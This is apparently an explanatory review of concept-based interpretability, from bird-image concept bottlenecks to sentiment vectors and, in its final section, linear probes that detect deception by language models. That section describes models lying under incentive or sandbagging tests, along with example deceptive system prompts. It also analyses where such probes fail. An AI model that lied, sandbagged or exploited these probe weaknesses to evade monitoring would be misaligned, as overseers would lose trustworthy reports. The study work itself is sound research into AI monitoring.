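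The 5.5-point drop in the standard bottleneck's attribute accuracy can matter, even though it is small next to the collapse in species accuracy. If the models used the usual 112 attributes, the number of wrong ones rises from about 10 to about 16 per picture, and similar species may differ in only a few. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from how unnatural a bird looks without its surroundings. Because the test leaves the bird intact, it can't show whether a model predicts wing attributes from the beak.

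Huang and colleagues use an integrity score to try to detect such problems by examining the network's filters. They sort the filters of one layer into 16 groups of filters that tend to be active together. Coherence measures whether the filters in a group all correlate most strongly with the same attribute. Coverage is the share of an attribute's relevant filters that fall in a single group. The integrity score is the square root of their product. The model in the last row has an extra training term that makes filters within a group more alike. It lost the least accuracy when the background was removed, and the same was true on collections of animals and faces.

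Each figure comes from one training run, and the score depends on the number of groups. For the model with grouped filters, it is 0.69 with 8 groups and 0.38 with 64. Huang and colleagues concede that a high score doesn't guarantee the filters respond to the intended evidence. They correlate filters with the same labels that detectors learn from, so a filter that responds to a species could count as solid support for "red wing".

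With a tenth of the attribute labels, their model with grouped filters kept 92 per cent of its species accuracy, which they take as a sign that it uses labels efficiently. It got 88.3 per cent of the attributes right, so it may have learned most of them from fewer examples. Its concept scores may also carry species information that did not come from the attribute labels.

### Concepts defined by a few words

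Labelling 112 attributes is a lot of work, so many newer bottlenecks don't use human labels. The developer supplies only a phrase such as "red wing", and a vision-language model, trained on pictures paired with text, links the phrase to images. Some versions use the vision-language model's numerical representation of the phrase directly as the concept vector. In others, the vision-language model labels the training pictures and a small layer learns to reproduce those labels. The meaning of "red wing" then depends on how people used such words in the vision-language model's training data.

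Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that a correct final answer is very weak evidence that such concepts work. When they replaced the concept vectors with random ones on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the models did nearly as well as models with the same number of meaningful concepts.

A small example explains why. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and we define two meaningless concepts:

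"red wing" = a₁ + 2a₂

"curved beak" = 3a₁ − a₂

A linear head can undo this, because

a₁ = ("red wing" + 2 × "curved beak")/7

a₂ = (3 × "red wing" − "curved beak")/7

It recovers everything the layer contained and can classify birds as well as it could without the bottleneck. Real layers have hundreds of activations, but these tend to vary together, so fewer concepts than activations may be enough.

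Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested the concepts themselves, using the artificial shapes from Elements. Each picture showed one object with one of four shapes, three colours and three textures, which makes 10 concepts and 36 classes. They trained one head as usual and also used a fixed head that applies the true rule, such as "red, striped and square means class 5", and so can't adapt to concepts that mean something other than their labels.

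| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Answers correct, trained head | Answers correct, fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained head is nearly perfect in every row. With labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, the fixed head barely beats the 3 per cent expected from guessing. Its concept accuracy of 85 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because every object has only three of the ten properties and a detector that always predicted "absent" would score 70 per cent.

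Random errors did little harm even though they affected a quarter of the labels. Let c be the true label, c̃ the label used for training and a the activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training still finds the right concept if the average of (c̃ − c)a is zero, that is, if the errors are unrelated to the activations. Random errors meet this condition. If a vision-language model labels every bird near water as having webbed feet, however, its errors violate the condition, and a detector trained on its labels will learn to detect water.

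Flat shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs these models learned from, so the table probably overstates how badly the models would label birds. But a user who knows only the final accuracy can't tell which row of the table applies.

### The name transfer game

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define when a model's concept means what its label says. They treat the user as an outside observer who looks at the same pictures as the model but describes them in their own vocabulary. This vocabulary need not match the causes of a picture's appearance. We call an apple red without knowing the biology of ripening, and a colour-blind person may not distinguish colours that differ physically.

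The user decides which names fit the model's units by playing what Marconato and colleagues call a name transfer game. It works as if the user had a knob for each of their concepts and a display of the model's units. The user turns the "red wing" knob and watches the display. If one unit changes predictably, and only that knob changes it, the unit can take the name "red wing".

The knobs are needed because looking at more birds won't do. Suppose every red-winged species in the data has a curved beak and every other species a straight one. Let w be how red the wing is and b how curved the beak is, each from 0 to 1. Here are four units that a developer might have labelled "red wing":

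| What the unit computes | Change when only the wing turns from brown to red | Change when only the beak turns from straight to curved | Disentangled? | Name it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | +1 | 0 | Yes | Red wing |
| b | 0 | +1 | Yes | Curved beak |
| (w + b)/2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | No | Neither |
| 4w(1 − w) | 0 | 0 | Yes | Neither |

If wings are either fully red or not red at all, the first three units predict the label correctly for every bird in the data. Telling them apart requires a picture, real or edited, of a red-winged bird with a straight beak.

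Disentanglement means that each unit depends on at most one of the underlying properties. If that property stays fixed, changing the others must leave the unit alone. The average of w and b fails, because the beak still moves it when the wing is fixed. Alignment demands more. A unit M is aligned with a concept G if

M = μ(G, N)

where N is independent noise and the average of μ either always rises or always falls as G increases. The unit 4w(1 − w) depends on the wing alone, so it is disentangled. But it rises to 1 as the wing turns half red and then falls back to 0, so it gives brown and red wings the same value. No user could make sense of it.

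The second unit is the most instructive for CUB. It is disentangled and perfectly aligned with "curved beak", and its only fault is its name, which came from the training label without anyone playing the game to check it. Hiding part of a bird is a crude way of turning a knob, and the hummingbird scores that rose when the relevant parts were hidden should have fallen.

Marconato and colleagues also loosen the definition for related concepts. "Grey legs" and "black legs" are both values of leg colour, so several units may share that block of concepts as long as they encode nothing from outside it. Where one concept causes another, the units must reproduce the effect. For example, heating metal changes its colour, so the unit for colour should change accordingly when the user raises the temperature.

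The definition also covers leakage, where concept scores contain information that they shouldn't. Suppose a model has units for wings and beaks, and we vary the birds' tails independently of both. Leakage is how much those units improve the best possible prediction of tail length, measured in average log-likelihood. If long and short tails are equally common and the units predict the length perfectly, the leakage is log 2, or one bit. Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage is zero for aligned units.

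The definition requires pictures in which one attribute changes and the rest stay the same, and such photographs of birds are rare. It also makes alignment depend on the person. For example, one of the CUB attributes is an "all-purpose" bill. A unit could match the annotators' use of that phrase exactly and still mislead a birdwatcher who takes it to mean something else.

### Looking up what a concept refers to

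Without knobs, a user might at least look at what the model counts as an example. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues designed a bottleneck for this purpose in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), published in April. Their model cuts a picture into parts, compares each part with a limited set of learned prototypes and picks the most similar one. Every prototype has an image and a list of concepts, and the part takes over the concepts on the list. The definition of a concept is therefore open to inspection:

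"red" is present ⇔ some part looks like prototype 1, or like prototype 2, or …

The model converts each prototype into its image and back before using it, so that the prototype can't contain information the image doesn't show. Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a real image.

If a user finds a picture of the digit 1 listed as a 5, they can delete the prototype or change its list. Colamonaco and colleagues tested this by training on handwritten digits with deliberately corrupted labels. Deleting the bad prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent, and correcting their lists raised it from 92.8 to 97.8. Users of an ordinary bottleneck have no comparable way to repair a concept permanently.

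On the bird data, the model was about as accurate as a standard bottleneck, with 90.0 against 89.9 per cent for attributes and 63.4 against 63.6 per cent for species. Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole picture as a single part, so each prototype is a complete bird with a list such as "red wing, curved beak, black eyes". The user can confirm that this bird has red wings, but not that the wings are why the model matches another bird to it. The units w, b and (w + b)/2 could all produce the same prototype with the same list. The pictures are more informative for faces and digits, where the model works with separate parts, because anything outside the part can't have influenced the match. But the user still can't tell which similarities within the part influenced it.

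A related problem is that correcting one attribute may change others, because the model can rule out every prototype that disagrees with the correction. For example, correcting a wing attribute can change what the model predicts about the beak. This made corrections particularly effective on CUB, where attributes are strongly correlated. The additional changes help when a bird is typical of its species but do harm when it is unusual, a risk that Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge.

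They claim that people can verify the concepts, and they support this with example tables in which the listed concepts are easy to recognize, but they did not test it with users. Müller and Klausing's railway experiment gives some reason to do so, since hardly anyone in it gave lower ratings to images that all had the same background. Using more prototypes makes the model more accurate but also gives the user more to check.

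### Distinctions the user doesn't have

All these methods test whether the model conforms to the user's vocabulary. But a model may be good at its task because it relies on distinctions the user has no word for. Explaining it in the user's concepts then gives a familiar account that misdescribes what the model did. A bottleneck model with strict concept scores loses such a distinction and performs worse. If the scores aren't strict, the existing units can encode the distinction as well. Requiring the user's words can then itself make the labels wrong, because "red wing" comes to mean red wing plus whatever else was useful.

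In *Concept frustration* (March 2026), Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues try to detect such missing concepts. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two distances, to the North Pole and to the South Pole. The traveller expects that getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other, but going down a deep hole brings the traveller closer to both. Without the concept of depth, these two valid concepts seem inconsistent.

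Their measure looks for the same pattern in a network. It compares the vectors of two known concepts, q₁ and q₂, with features dⱼ that a sparse autoencoder finds in the same activations without labels. Ordinary cosine similarity would count features that have nothing to do with the task, so they train a separate network without concepts on the same task and weight directions by their effect on its answer:

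⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀFv, where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ

Here p is that network's probability for one of the two answers, g is the gradient of its output, and the average covers inputs about which it is fairly unsure. Let Z be the resulting similarity between the two known concepts, and S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ their similarities with feature j. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ⱼS₂ⱼ)

and the score for the pair is the largest value of |S₁ⱼS₂ⱼ| among the features for which this holds, or 0 if there are none.

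Suppose two known concepts have a similarity of 0.5, and a hidden feature has a similarity of 0.5 with one and −0.5 with the other. The product of the hidden feature's two similarities is −0.25, which differs in sign from the similarity between the known concepts, so the score is 0.25. "Frustration" is a slightly dramatic name for this, since the pattern is surprising only to someone who expects two directions that are both similar to a third to be similar to each other. Three directions in a plane with angles of 60, 60 and 120 degrees between them have exactly these similarities.

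The measure also cannot detect a missing concept, however important, if the gradient g points the same way for every input, as it does when the network without concepts is linear. All similarities are then 1 or −1, S₁ⱼS₂ⱼ always equals Z, and no frustration appears.

A simpler case than theirs shows why a missing concept can hurt. Let x be a known concept with variance 1 and u = rx + e a hidden one, where e is independent noise with variance 1. Both are normally distributed, and the right answer is "yes" when x + u > 0. A model that knows only x can do no better than

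accuracy = ½ + arctan(1 + r)/π

for r above −1. This is 81 per cent for r = 0.5, when the hidden concept tends to agree with the known one, 75 per cent for r = 0 and 65 per cent for r = −0.5. In 600 simulated datasets with several concepts, Parisini and colleagues likewise found that bottleneck models were less accurate when the hidden concepts worked against the known ones than when they reinforced them, whereas networks without a bottleneck did equally well in both cases. The frustration score was higher in the first case, and a version based on ordinary cosine similarity didn't reliably show the difference.

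Parisini and colleagues used CUB for their test on real pictures, with the task of telling gulls from terns. The known concepts are "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape", which tend to occur together in these birds. A third attribute, "solid wing pattern", tends to occur with white upperparts but without the gull-like shape. They trained one bottleneck with the first two attributes and another with all three, and measured the frustration between the first two in each. They did the same for sarcastic headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and sentiment intensity as the third.

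In both tasks, frustration was lower when the model had the third concept. The evidence is weak, since the p-value was 0.0488 in each case and came from ten rounds of cross-validation whose training sets overlap. But it suggests that adding a concept also changed how the model represented the two it already had.

### Can the user learn the missing word?

One reply to the objection is that our vocabulary can grow. If the model uses a distinction we lack, we can learn it, as the traveller learns about depth. Parisini and colleagues compare this to scientific discoveries that force people to rethink familiar concepts.

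The reply works well for a birdwatcher who has never paid attention to solid wing patterns, because someone can point them out in a minute and the explanation can then mention them. But in this experiment, the researchers had removed the missing concept from a list that people had written, so nobody had to work out what an unnamed feature meant. Interpreting such features is hard, as Hill and colleagues found when volunteers rejected many of the labels for discovered sub-concepts. And a distinction that depends on hundreds of faint differences between pixels may have no description that a person could learn to apply.

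The measure wouldn't find every missing concept either, because a hidden concept unrelated to the known ones can strongly affect the output without causing any frustration. It is safer to compare the bottleneck with a network that has no concept layer. If that network is clearly more accurate, the vocabulary probably leaves something out. If the two are equally accurate, the user still has to rule out leakage, for instance with the fixed head that Schmalwasser and colleagues used.

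Extending the vocabulary may also change how the model represents the existing concepts. If it does, an earlier explanation of "white upperparts" may no longer hold, and the user has to check the familiar names again along with the new one.

Some users need only part of the vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues point out that only the concepts that appear in an explanation have to be aligned, and only for the cases it covers. A user who asks whether a model uses leg colour to identify anis can get a true answer without knowing what else it uses, provided that the "grey legs" unit really responds to the legs. But if the user asks why the model classified a bird as a cowbird, they need to know how much of the decision their concepts leave unexplained, even if nobody can yet name the rest.

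## Sentiment and story-based concepts in language models

People who study language models often define a concept by pairs of texts, such as a pleased and an annoyed message about the same meal, because such pairs are easy to write. Photographs of a bird that differ only in wing colour are much harder to find. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes activations for every token in each layer. The researcher uses the activations at the last token or averages them over the text. The concept vector is the average difference in activations between the two texts of a pair, which equals the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. Pairing the texts ensures that both sets cover the same topics, and it reduces noise because whatever a topic adds to both texts cancels out.

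### The opposite is part of the concept

The direction computed for a concept from pairs of texts depends on what someone chooses the second text in each pair to express. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for how pleasant a message is and one for how intense it is. They average (1, 1) for pleased messages, (−1, 1) for annoyed ones and (0, 0) for neutral ones. Subtracting the averages gives (2, 0) for "pleased" as opposed to "annoyed" and (1, 1) for "pleased" as opposed to "neutral". The cosine similarity between these two directions is 0.71.

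A user may want to know whether pleased customers make the model write more exclamation marks. If the number of exclamation marks depends only on intensity, its derivative is zero along the first vector and positive along the second. Both answers are correct, because pleased customers get more exclamation marks than neutral ones but no more than annoyed ones. The second vector would be useless for finding complaints, since annoyed and neutral messages both project to 0. As with the skin lesions, the examples that lack the concept help to define it.

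In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) treat a concept and its antagonist as one unit. They criticize an earlier method that compared each emotion with the average of all the others. Most of the others are negative, so a "calm" vector mainly represents the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and its meaning shifts when the list of emotions changes. Contrasting "calm" only with "anxious" keeps the comparison the same regardless of which other emotions are on the list.

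Defining a concept by contrast with a named opposite can still add pleasantness to its vector. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the strongest direction shared by many of their concept vectors seemed to run from bad to good. In a Llama model, the vector for earning versus breaking trust had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with this direction, which therefore accounts for 81 per cent of the vector's squared length. For collaboration versus sabotage, the similarity was 0.87. Contrasting collaboration with working alone would presumably give a vector with less of this component. "Good" is only a rough name for the direction, though. The average concept vector, which closely follows it, had a similarity of only about 0.3 with a vector made from five-star and one-star product reviews. That is far above chance but leaves most of the direction unexplained.

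### Pleased and annoyed in three languages

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) tested how much a sentiment vector depends on the particular message pairs used in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. Native speakers of English, Hausa and Yoruba wrote 100 pairs per language, four on each of 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. The researchers didn't test "pleased" against "neutral".

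Their measure is split-half agreement. They used ten topics to choose a layer and divided the other fifteen into groups of seven and eight. They computed a vector from each group and took the cosine similarity of the two vectors, then averaged the result over 100 random divisions. Pairs on the same topic always stayed in the same group, because a shared topic could make the vectors look more alike. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the ten layer-selection topics and tested it on the other fifteen. These are the results for the last token, with agreement first and the probe's accuracy second:

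| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.85 / 98% | 0.70 / 77% | 0.10 / 63% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.87 / 100% | 0.76 / 81% | 0.40 / 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.80 / 99% | 0.60 / 81% | 0.19 / 63% |
| AfroLlama | 0.74 / 97% | 0.59 / 87% | 0.33 / 74% |

Said and colleagues correctly conclude that a model's sentiment can remain predictable even when the vector is unstable. But accuracy also falls from English to Hausa to Yoruba, and 63 per cent isn't far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The mismatch between agreement and accuracy is clearer within a language. Among the Hausa results, AfroLlama has the lowest agreement and the highest accuracy. When the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens, AfroLlama's English vectors had an agreement of only 0.46, but the probe was 92 per cent accurate.

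The accuracy figures, however, measure the probe's performance, not that of the difference-of-means vectors whose agreement is reported with them. When the researchers compared probes trained on separate halves of the topics, the probes' directions agreed even less than the differences of means in all 23 usable combinations of model, language and method. For English in the smallest Gemma model, agreement was 0.52 for the probes and 0.86 for the differences of means. The comparison favours the difference of means because the researchers had chosen the layers to maximize its agreement.

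Low agreement may also just mean that there were too few pairs. If r is the agreement with a given number of pairs and the noise is independent from pair to pair, the agreement with k times as many is

rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Each half contained about 30 pairs. By this formula, the smallest Gemma model would need about 50 pairs per half for an agreement of 0.9 in English and about 2,400 in Yoruba, spread over many new topics. So the model may well have a stable direction for Yoruba sentiment that 30 pairs are too few to detect. The Yoruba figure is very rough, because the confidence interval for the Yoruba agreement runs from −0.10 to 0.30.

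High agreement also does not establish that a vector represents sentiment. With activations averaged over the tokens, AfroLlama's Yoruba vectors had an agreement of 0.94 in one early layer, measured on the layer-selection topics. But the sentiment vector in that layer had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with a vector for sentence length, so it hardly distinguished sentiment from length. A user who looked only at agreement would have chosen this layer. Said and colleagues had decided to exclude layers where the similarity to the length vector was 0.15 or more, which left no usable layer in this case.

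The vectors also depended on whether the texts were native writing or translations. For Hausa and Yoruba, the median similarity between vectors from native writing and vectors from translations of the English pairs was 0.34 for human translations and 0.40 for machine translations. In seven of the fifteen comparisons with machine translations, the similarity was lower than the level estimated for sampling noise alone, by more than the uncertainty. People who write in Hausa about being annoyed may choose different words and occasions from those in a translated English complaint.

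These results don't explain why the languages differ. The models split Yoruba words into more tokens than English ones, but they were probably also trained on less Yoruba. Each language had three writers, who each wrote about their own topics, so a new set of topics can also mean a different mix of writers.

### A thousand concepts from stories

Scherbakov and colleagues avoid the shortage of examples by having language models write them. For each of 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety, people supply only the names of the concept and its antagonist, plus a sentence or two on how they differ. One pair contrasts genuine goal pursuit with "reward hacking", in which an agent collects credit without achieving the goal.

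A generator model writes a situation and then two stories about it, one for each side. Two generators, five languages, ten genres and ten situations for each combination give 1,000 stories per side. The researchers run the stories through six other models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they skip the first 50 tokens of every story, average the remaining activations and take the difference between the two sides' means.

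The numbers can also be used to check the formula above. With 8 stories per side, independently made vectors had an agreement of 0.39 to 0.47. From this, the formula predicts 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which is exactly what Scherbakov and colleagues measured when they drew the stories for the two sides separately. When they kept each story with its partner, vectors from 250 pairs had an agreement of about 0.99, whereas the formula predicts 0.96 without pairing. By this calculation, pairing removes about three quarters of the noise.

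They also tested whether it matters who writes the stories. They left out one language, genre or generator, made a vector from the rest, and compared it with a vector made from the omitted stories alone:

| Left out | AUC on the omitted stories | Cosine similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.95–0.96 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.91–0.92 |
| One generator | 0.993–0.998 | 0.87 |

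Random halves of the full set, each as large as one generator's share, gave vectors with a similarity of over 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain the lower similarity between generators. The two generators' stories produce slightly different vectors for each concept, about 30 degrees apart, even though both generators received the same description. Detection is only slightly worse as a result, but the test is easy, since a classifier that used only the words in the English stories, without any activations, reached a median AUC of 0.986.

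But the vectors don't seem to depend on a few telltale words. For ten concepts, the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral nouns such as "thing" and made the vectors again. Eight of the new vectors had a similarity of at least 0.94 with the old ones. The lowest similarity was 0.78, for "utilitarian push".

In a harder test on real text, Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web texts for those that projected most strongly towards either side of each pair. They marked the passages responsible, then used a language model to check whether at least one clearly expressed the intended side. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each of the three model families, and about nine in ten had 64 or more. But about half of the top candidates failed this check, so a single strong projection is weak evidence that a text is about the concept.

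Finally, the researchers steered a model by adding the vectors to its activations while it answered neutral questions. The same judge rated the answers from 0 to 2 on relevance, fluency and how clearly they expressed the concept. The combined score averaged 1.18 to 1.27 at the best settings. Strong steering sometimes damaged the text. When the researchers steered the Qwen model towards the antagonists at full strength, 47 per cent of its answers became repetitive.

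These experiments vary the language, genre, generator and wording, but keep the same opposite for each concept. The claim that the opposite helps define the vector therefore rests on the argument about "calm", which is convincing but doesn't show how large the effect is. A full set of stories costs about 48 cents per pair, so it would be cheap to write a third story for each situation and compare, for example, the honesty vector obtained using lying as the opposite with the one obtained using tactful silence.

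### The best detector and the best lever

Scherbakov and colleagues use the same vector to find a concept and to steer a model towards it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether one vector can be best for both. They compared directions of the form (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance within the two classes. As with ridge regression, raising λ moves the direction from a linear classifier's towards the difference of means.

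The best direction for detecting sentiment can differ from the best direction for steering the model. Suppose positive reviews raise one activation by 1 on average and another by 3, with variances of 0.25 and 9 within each class. The difference of means is (1, 3), and its AUC is 0.78. The best detector is proportional to (4, 1/3) and has an AUC of 0.94. It gives the first activation more weight because that activation is a much more reliable sign of sentiment, despite its smaller change. If only the component of a step along the difference of means changes the model's behaviour, a step along the best detector has 39 per cent of the effect of an equally long step along the difference of means.

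Sadeghi and Becker tested this with truthfulness and sentiment in three models. For truthfulness, they contrasted true and false answers to questions and measured how much steering favoured the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they contrasted positive and negative restaurant and business reviews and measured how much steering favoured positive next words. Strong enough steering in any direction disrupts a model's predictions, so they compared the directions at strengths that changed predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

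In all six combinations, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. The best detectors had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, a direction close to the best detector had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means. Tests in other layers gave the same order in 59 of 60 combinations.

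It is less certain which direction steers best. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two had 27 to 56 per cent more effect. However, the texts used for detection differed from those used for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker matched them, this gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. For truthfulness, a direction near the best detector surprisingly steered one model 30 per cent better than the difference of means did, also with matched texts. The difference of means had lost most of its effect when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt.

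A user who wants to find annoyed customers should choose the vector that best separates annoyed messages from others in new data, which is usually a classifier's. A user who wants the model to sound less annoyed should start with the difference of means, try directions between it and the classifier's, and measure the change in tone and any side effects. TCAV also measures how a small step along the vector changes the output, so it is closer to steering than to detection. The difference of means includes everything else that differs between the two sets, as it did with red and triangles, so well-matched pairs are especially important for steering and TCAV.

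### When the label is broader than the examples

Sadeghi and Becker also made a vector for "unknown", to steer models towards admitting ignorance. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions six times and allowed it to answer "I don't know". They counted a question as unknown if none of the six answers was correct. But in 68 to 92 per cent of these cases, the model's main answer was that it didn't know. They point out that the vector therefore mostly separates questions the model declines from questions it can answer, and doesn't represent ignorance in general.

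The steering results fit this narrower meaning. With steering, the model declined 18 to 44 percentage points more of the questions it had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but only 2 to 5 points more of those where it had kept repeating the same wrong answer. Someone worried about confident mistakes might want a vector made from wrong answers alone, which the researchers didn't try.

Careful matching doesn't prevent this problem, as a study of driving scenes illustrates. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested small models that answer questions about images, using simulated pictures that differ in a single property. For "orientation", they made one dataset with a pedestrian moving left or right and another with a bicycle. The rest of the scene stays the same, so the background can't explain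 the difference.

When the researchers averaged the activations over the whole picture, linear probes did not find a general direction for orientation in any of the models. The probes sometimes succeeded, mainly at short distances, when given separate averages for the left and right parts of the picture. This suggests that the probes relied on the positions of the object's parts to determine its orientation.

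Such a probe may not transfer from one object to the other. Suppose four activations record a face on the left, a face on the right, handlebars on the left and handlebars on the right. The difference between pedestrians facing left and right is (1, −1, 0, 0), and the difference for bicycles is (0, 0, 1, −1). Each vector perfectly separates left from right on its own dataset, but their cosine similarity is 0. "Orientation" correctly describes what changes within each dataset, but neither vector represents orientation in general. A user who wants the general concept needs left-right pairs for many kinds of object, and should test the vector on a kind not included in those pairs.

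## Deception probes and the kind of deception they are trained on

"Deception" is another label that can be broader than its examples. Mistakes about it could be serious, because developers hope to use linear probes for deception to monitor language models in use. A probe adds little compute, since it uses activations that the model computes anyway, and it might detect a lie that looks harmless in the text. To train one, someone first has to decide which texts count as deceptive.

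### What counts as deception

The word can mean stating something false, trying to mislead someone, leaving out something important or following an instruction to lie. These often occur together, but they can come apart. Suppose a buyer asks a language model about a used car whose brakes, as the model's instructions mention, are worn:

| What happens | Known falsehood | Attempt to mislead | Instruction to deceive |
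|---|---|---|---|
| The seller tells the model to hide faults, and it claims the brakes are fine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The seller tells the model to hide faults, but it admits the brakes are worn | No | No | Yes |
| Without any such instruction, the model praises the new tyres to distract from the brakes | No | Yes | No |
| The buyer asks the model to play a crooked dealer, and it claims the brakes are fine | Yes | No | Yes |

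A model's intent is hard to establish, so many researchers look for something easier to check. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", statements a model makes while believing them to be false. Their definition explicitly leaves out intent and true statements that mislead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that models often state falsehoods without trying to mislead anyone.

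"Belief" also needs a definition. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) follows an existing benchmark in defining a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie.

### Training on an instruction

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common way of training deception probes. Each example begins with a system prompt, an instruction on how the model should behave. In the default pair of prompts, one tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The same statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, follows both prompts. The researchers insert the statement, so the model doesn't choose what to say.

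They average one layer's activations over the tokens of the statement and fit a logistic regression. It turns the activations a into a probability that the prompt was the deceptive one:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

The weights w are the concept vector. The average leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

The two sets contain the same statements and differ only in the instruction, so the deceptive set contains no more lies or omissions than the honest one. Natarajan and colleagues argue that the contrast between the sets captures the intent to deceive. That is possible if the instruction produces something like an intention in the model, but the pairs can't show it, because every example that might contain the intention also contains the instruction. The same problem arose with "red" and "triangle" when every red object was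 a triangle.

### Two thousand probes

To find out which choices matter most, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompts, statements, tokens and layers. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUC each choice explained. For the prompts, this is roughly the variance between the average AUCs of the different prompt pairs, divided by the variance of all the AUCs. They ran the analysis on Gemma 2 9B and repeated it on the larger Llama 3.3 70B:

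| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma | Share of variance, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens to average over | 0.6% | 0.3% |

In standard deviations, the choice of prompts mattered about √(70.6/2.7) ≈ 5 times as much as the choice of layer in Gemma. But the shares depend on the range of options tested. The researchers had dozens of prompt pairs but tried only three of Gemma's layers, and a wider range of layers might have mattered more.

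Natarajan and colleagues take the small effect of the statements as evidence that the probes detect intent. But each statement appears after both prompts, so most of its contribution cancels out. A probe that detected only the instruction would be just as insensitive to the choice of statements. The result does show that whoever writes the two prompts largely defines the concept.

### Sixteen kinds of deception

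The researchers next asked whether different kinds of deception need different prompts. They took 16 kinds from a 1991 book on human performance and had a language model write a pair of prompts for each. In shortened form, six of the pairs are:

| Kind | Honest prompt | Dishonest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Overt lie | State the truth exactly | State the opposite |
| Evasion | Answer directly | Deflect without an outright lie |
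| Partial truth | Tell the full truth | Leave out important details |
| Backstab | Say the same to every audience | Say what the listener wants to hear |
| Counterfeit | Cite only real sources | Make up sources |
| Forgery | Admit when you can't verify a claim | Fabricate details or evidence |

The "backstab" prompt describes something closer to flattery, so someone who chose a probe by its name could be surprised. The model also wrote seven control pairs about non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking, and 34 pairs that reword the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

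Natarajan and colleagues compared the probes' scores on the same texts and found that the 16 kinds fell into about four groups. The scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie had an average correlation of 0.85. The controls formed a separate group, which suggests that the deception probes respond to more than the presence of an unusual instruction.

"Counterfeit" stood alone, although its dishonest prompt is almost the same as the one for "forgery". Their honest prompts differ more, since one is about real sources and the other about admitting uncertainty. This difference in the negative sets may be why the two separated, as it was for regular and irregular vessels in the skin lesions.

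The probes also gave different results on role-play. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to speak for the aircraft maker Boeing and protect its reputation, even if that means leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether the company knew about a software problem before two crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The default probe flags this answer as deceptive, but the "overt lie" probe doesn't. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

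### Choosing a probe after the fact

They evaluated the probes on ten datasets of answers that the model had generated itself. In some the model had an incentive to lie, and in others it deliberately underperformed on a test, which is called sandbagging. These are the averages:

| Choice of probe | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompts | 0.689 | – |
| One probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
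| Best probe from the taxonomy for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

They used 50 examples from each of three datasets to choose the single probe, and didn't use them again. For the last row, they ran every probe on each dataset and reported the best result. A user can't do this with new texts, because finding the best probe requires knowing which answers are deceptive.

Choosing a probe this way also favours probes that scored well by chance. On a dataset of 200 examples, an AUC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors, the best would appear about 1.77 × 0.04 = 0.07 better than it is. The errors are not independent, since all the probes score the same texts, so the true bias is smaller. Still, 0.108 is an upper limit on what a user could gain by choosing among these probes. The limit does not apply to linear probes in general, because probes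 trained on labelled examples from the same dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

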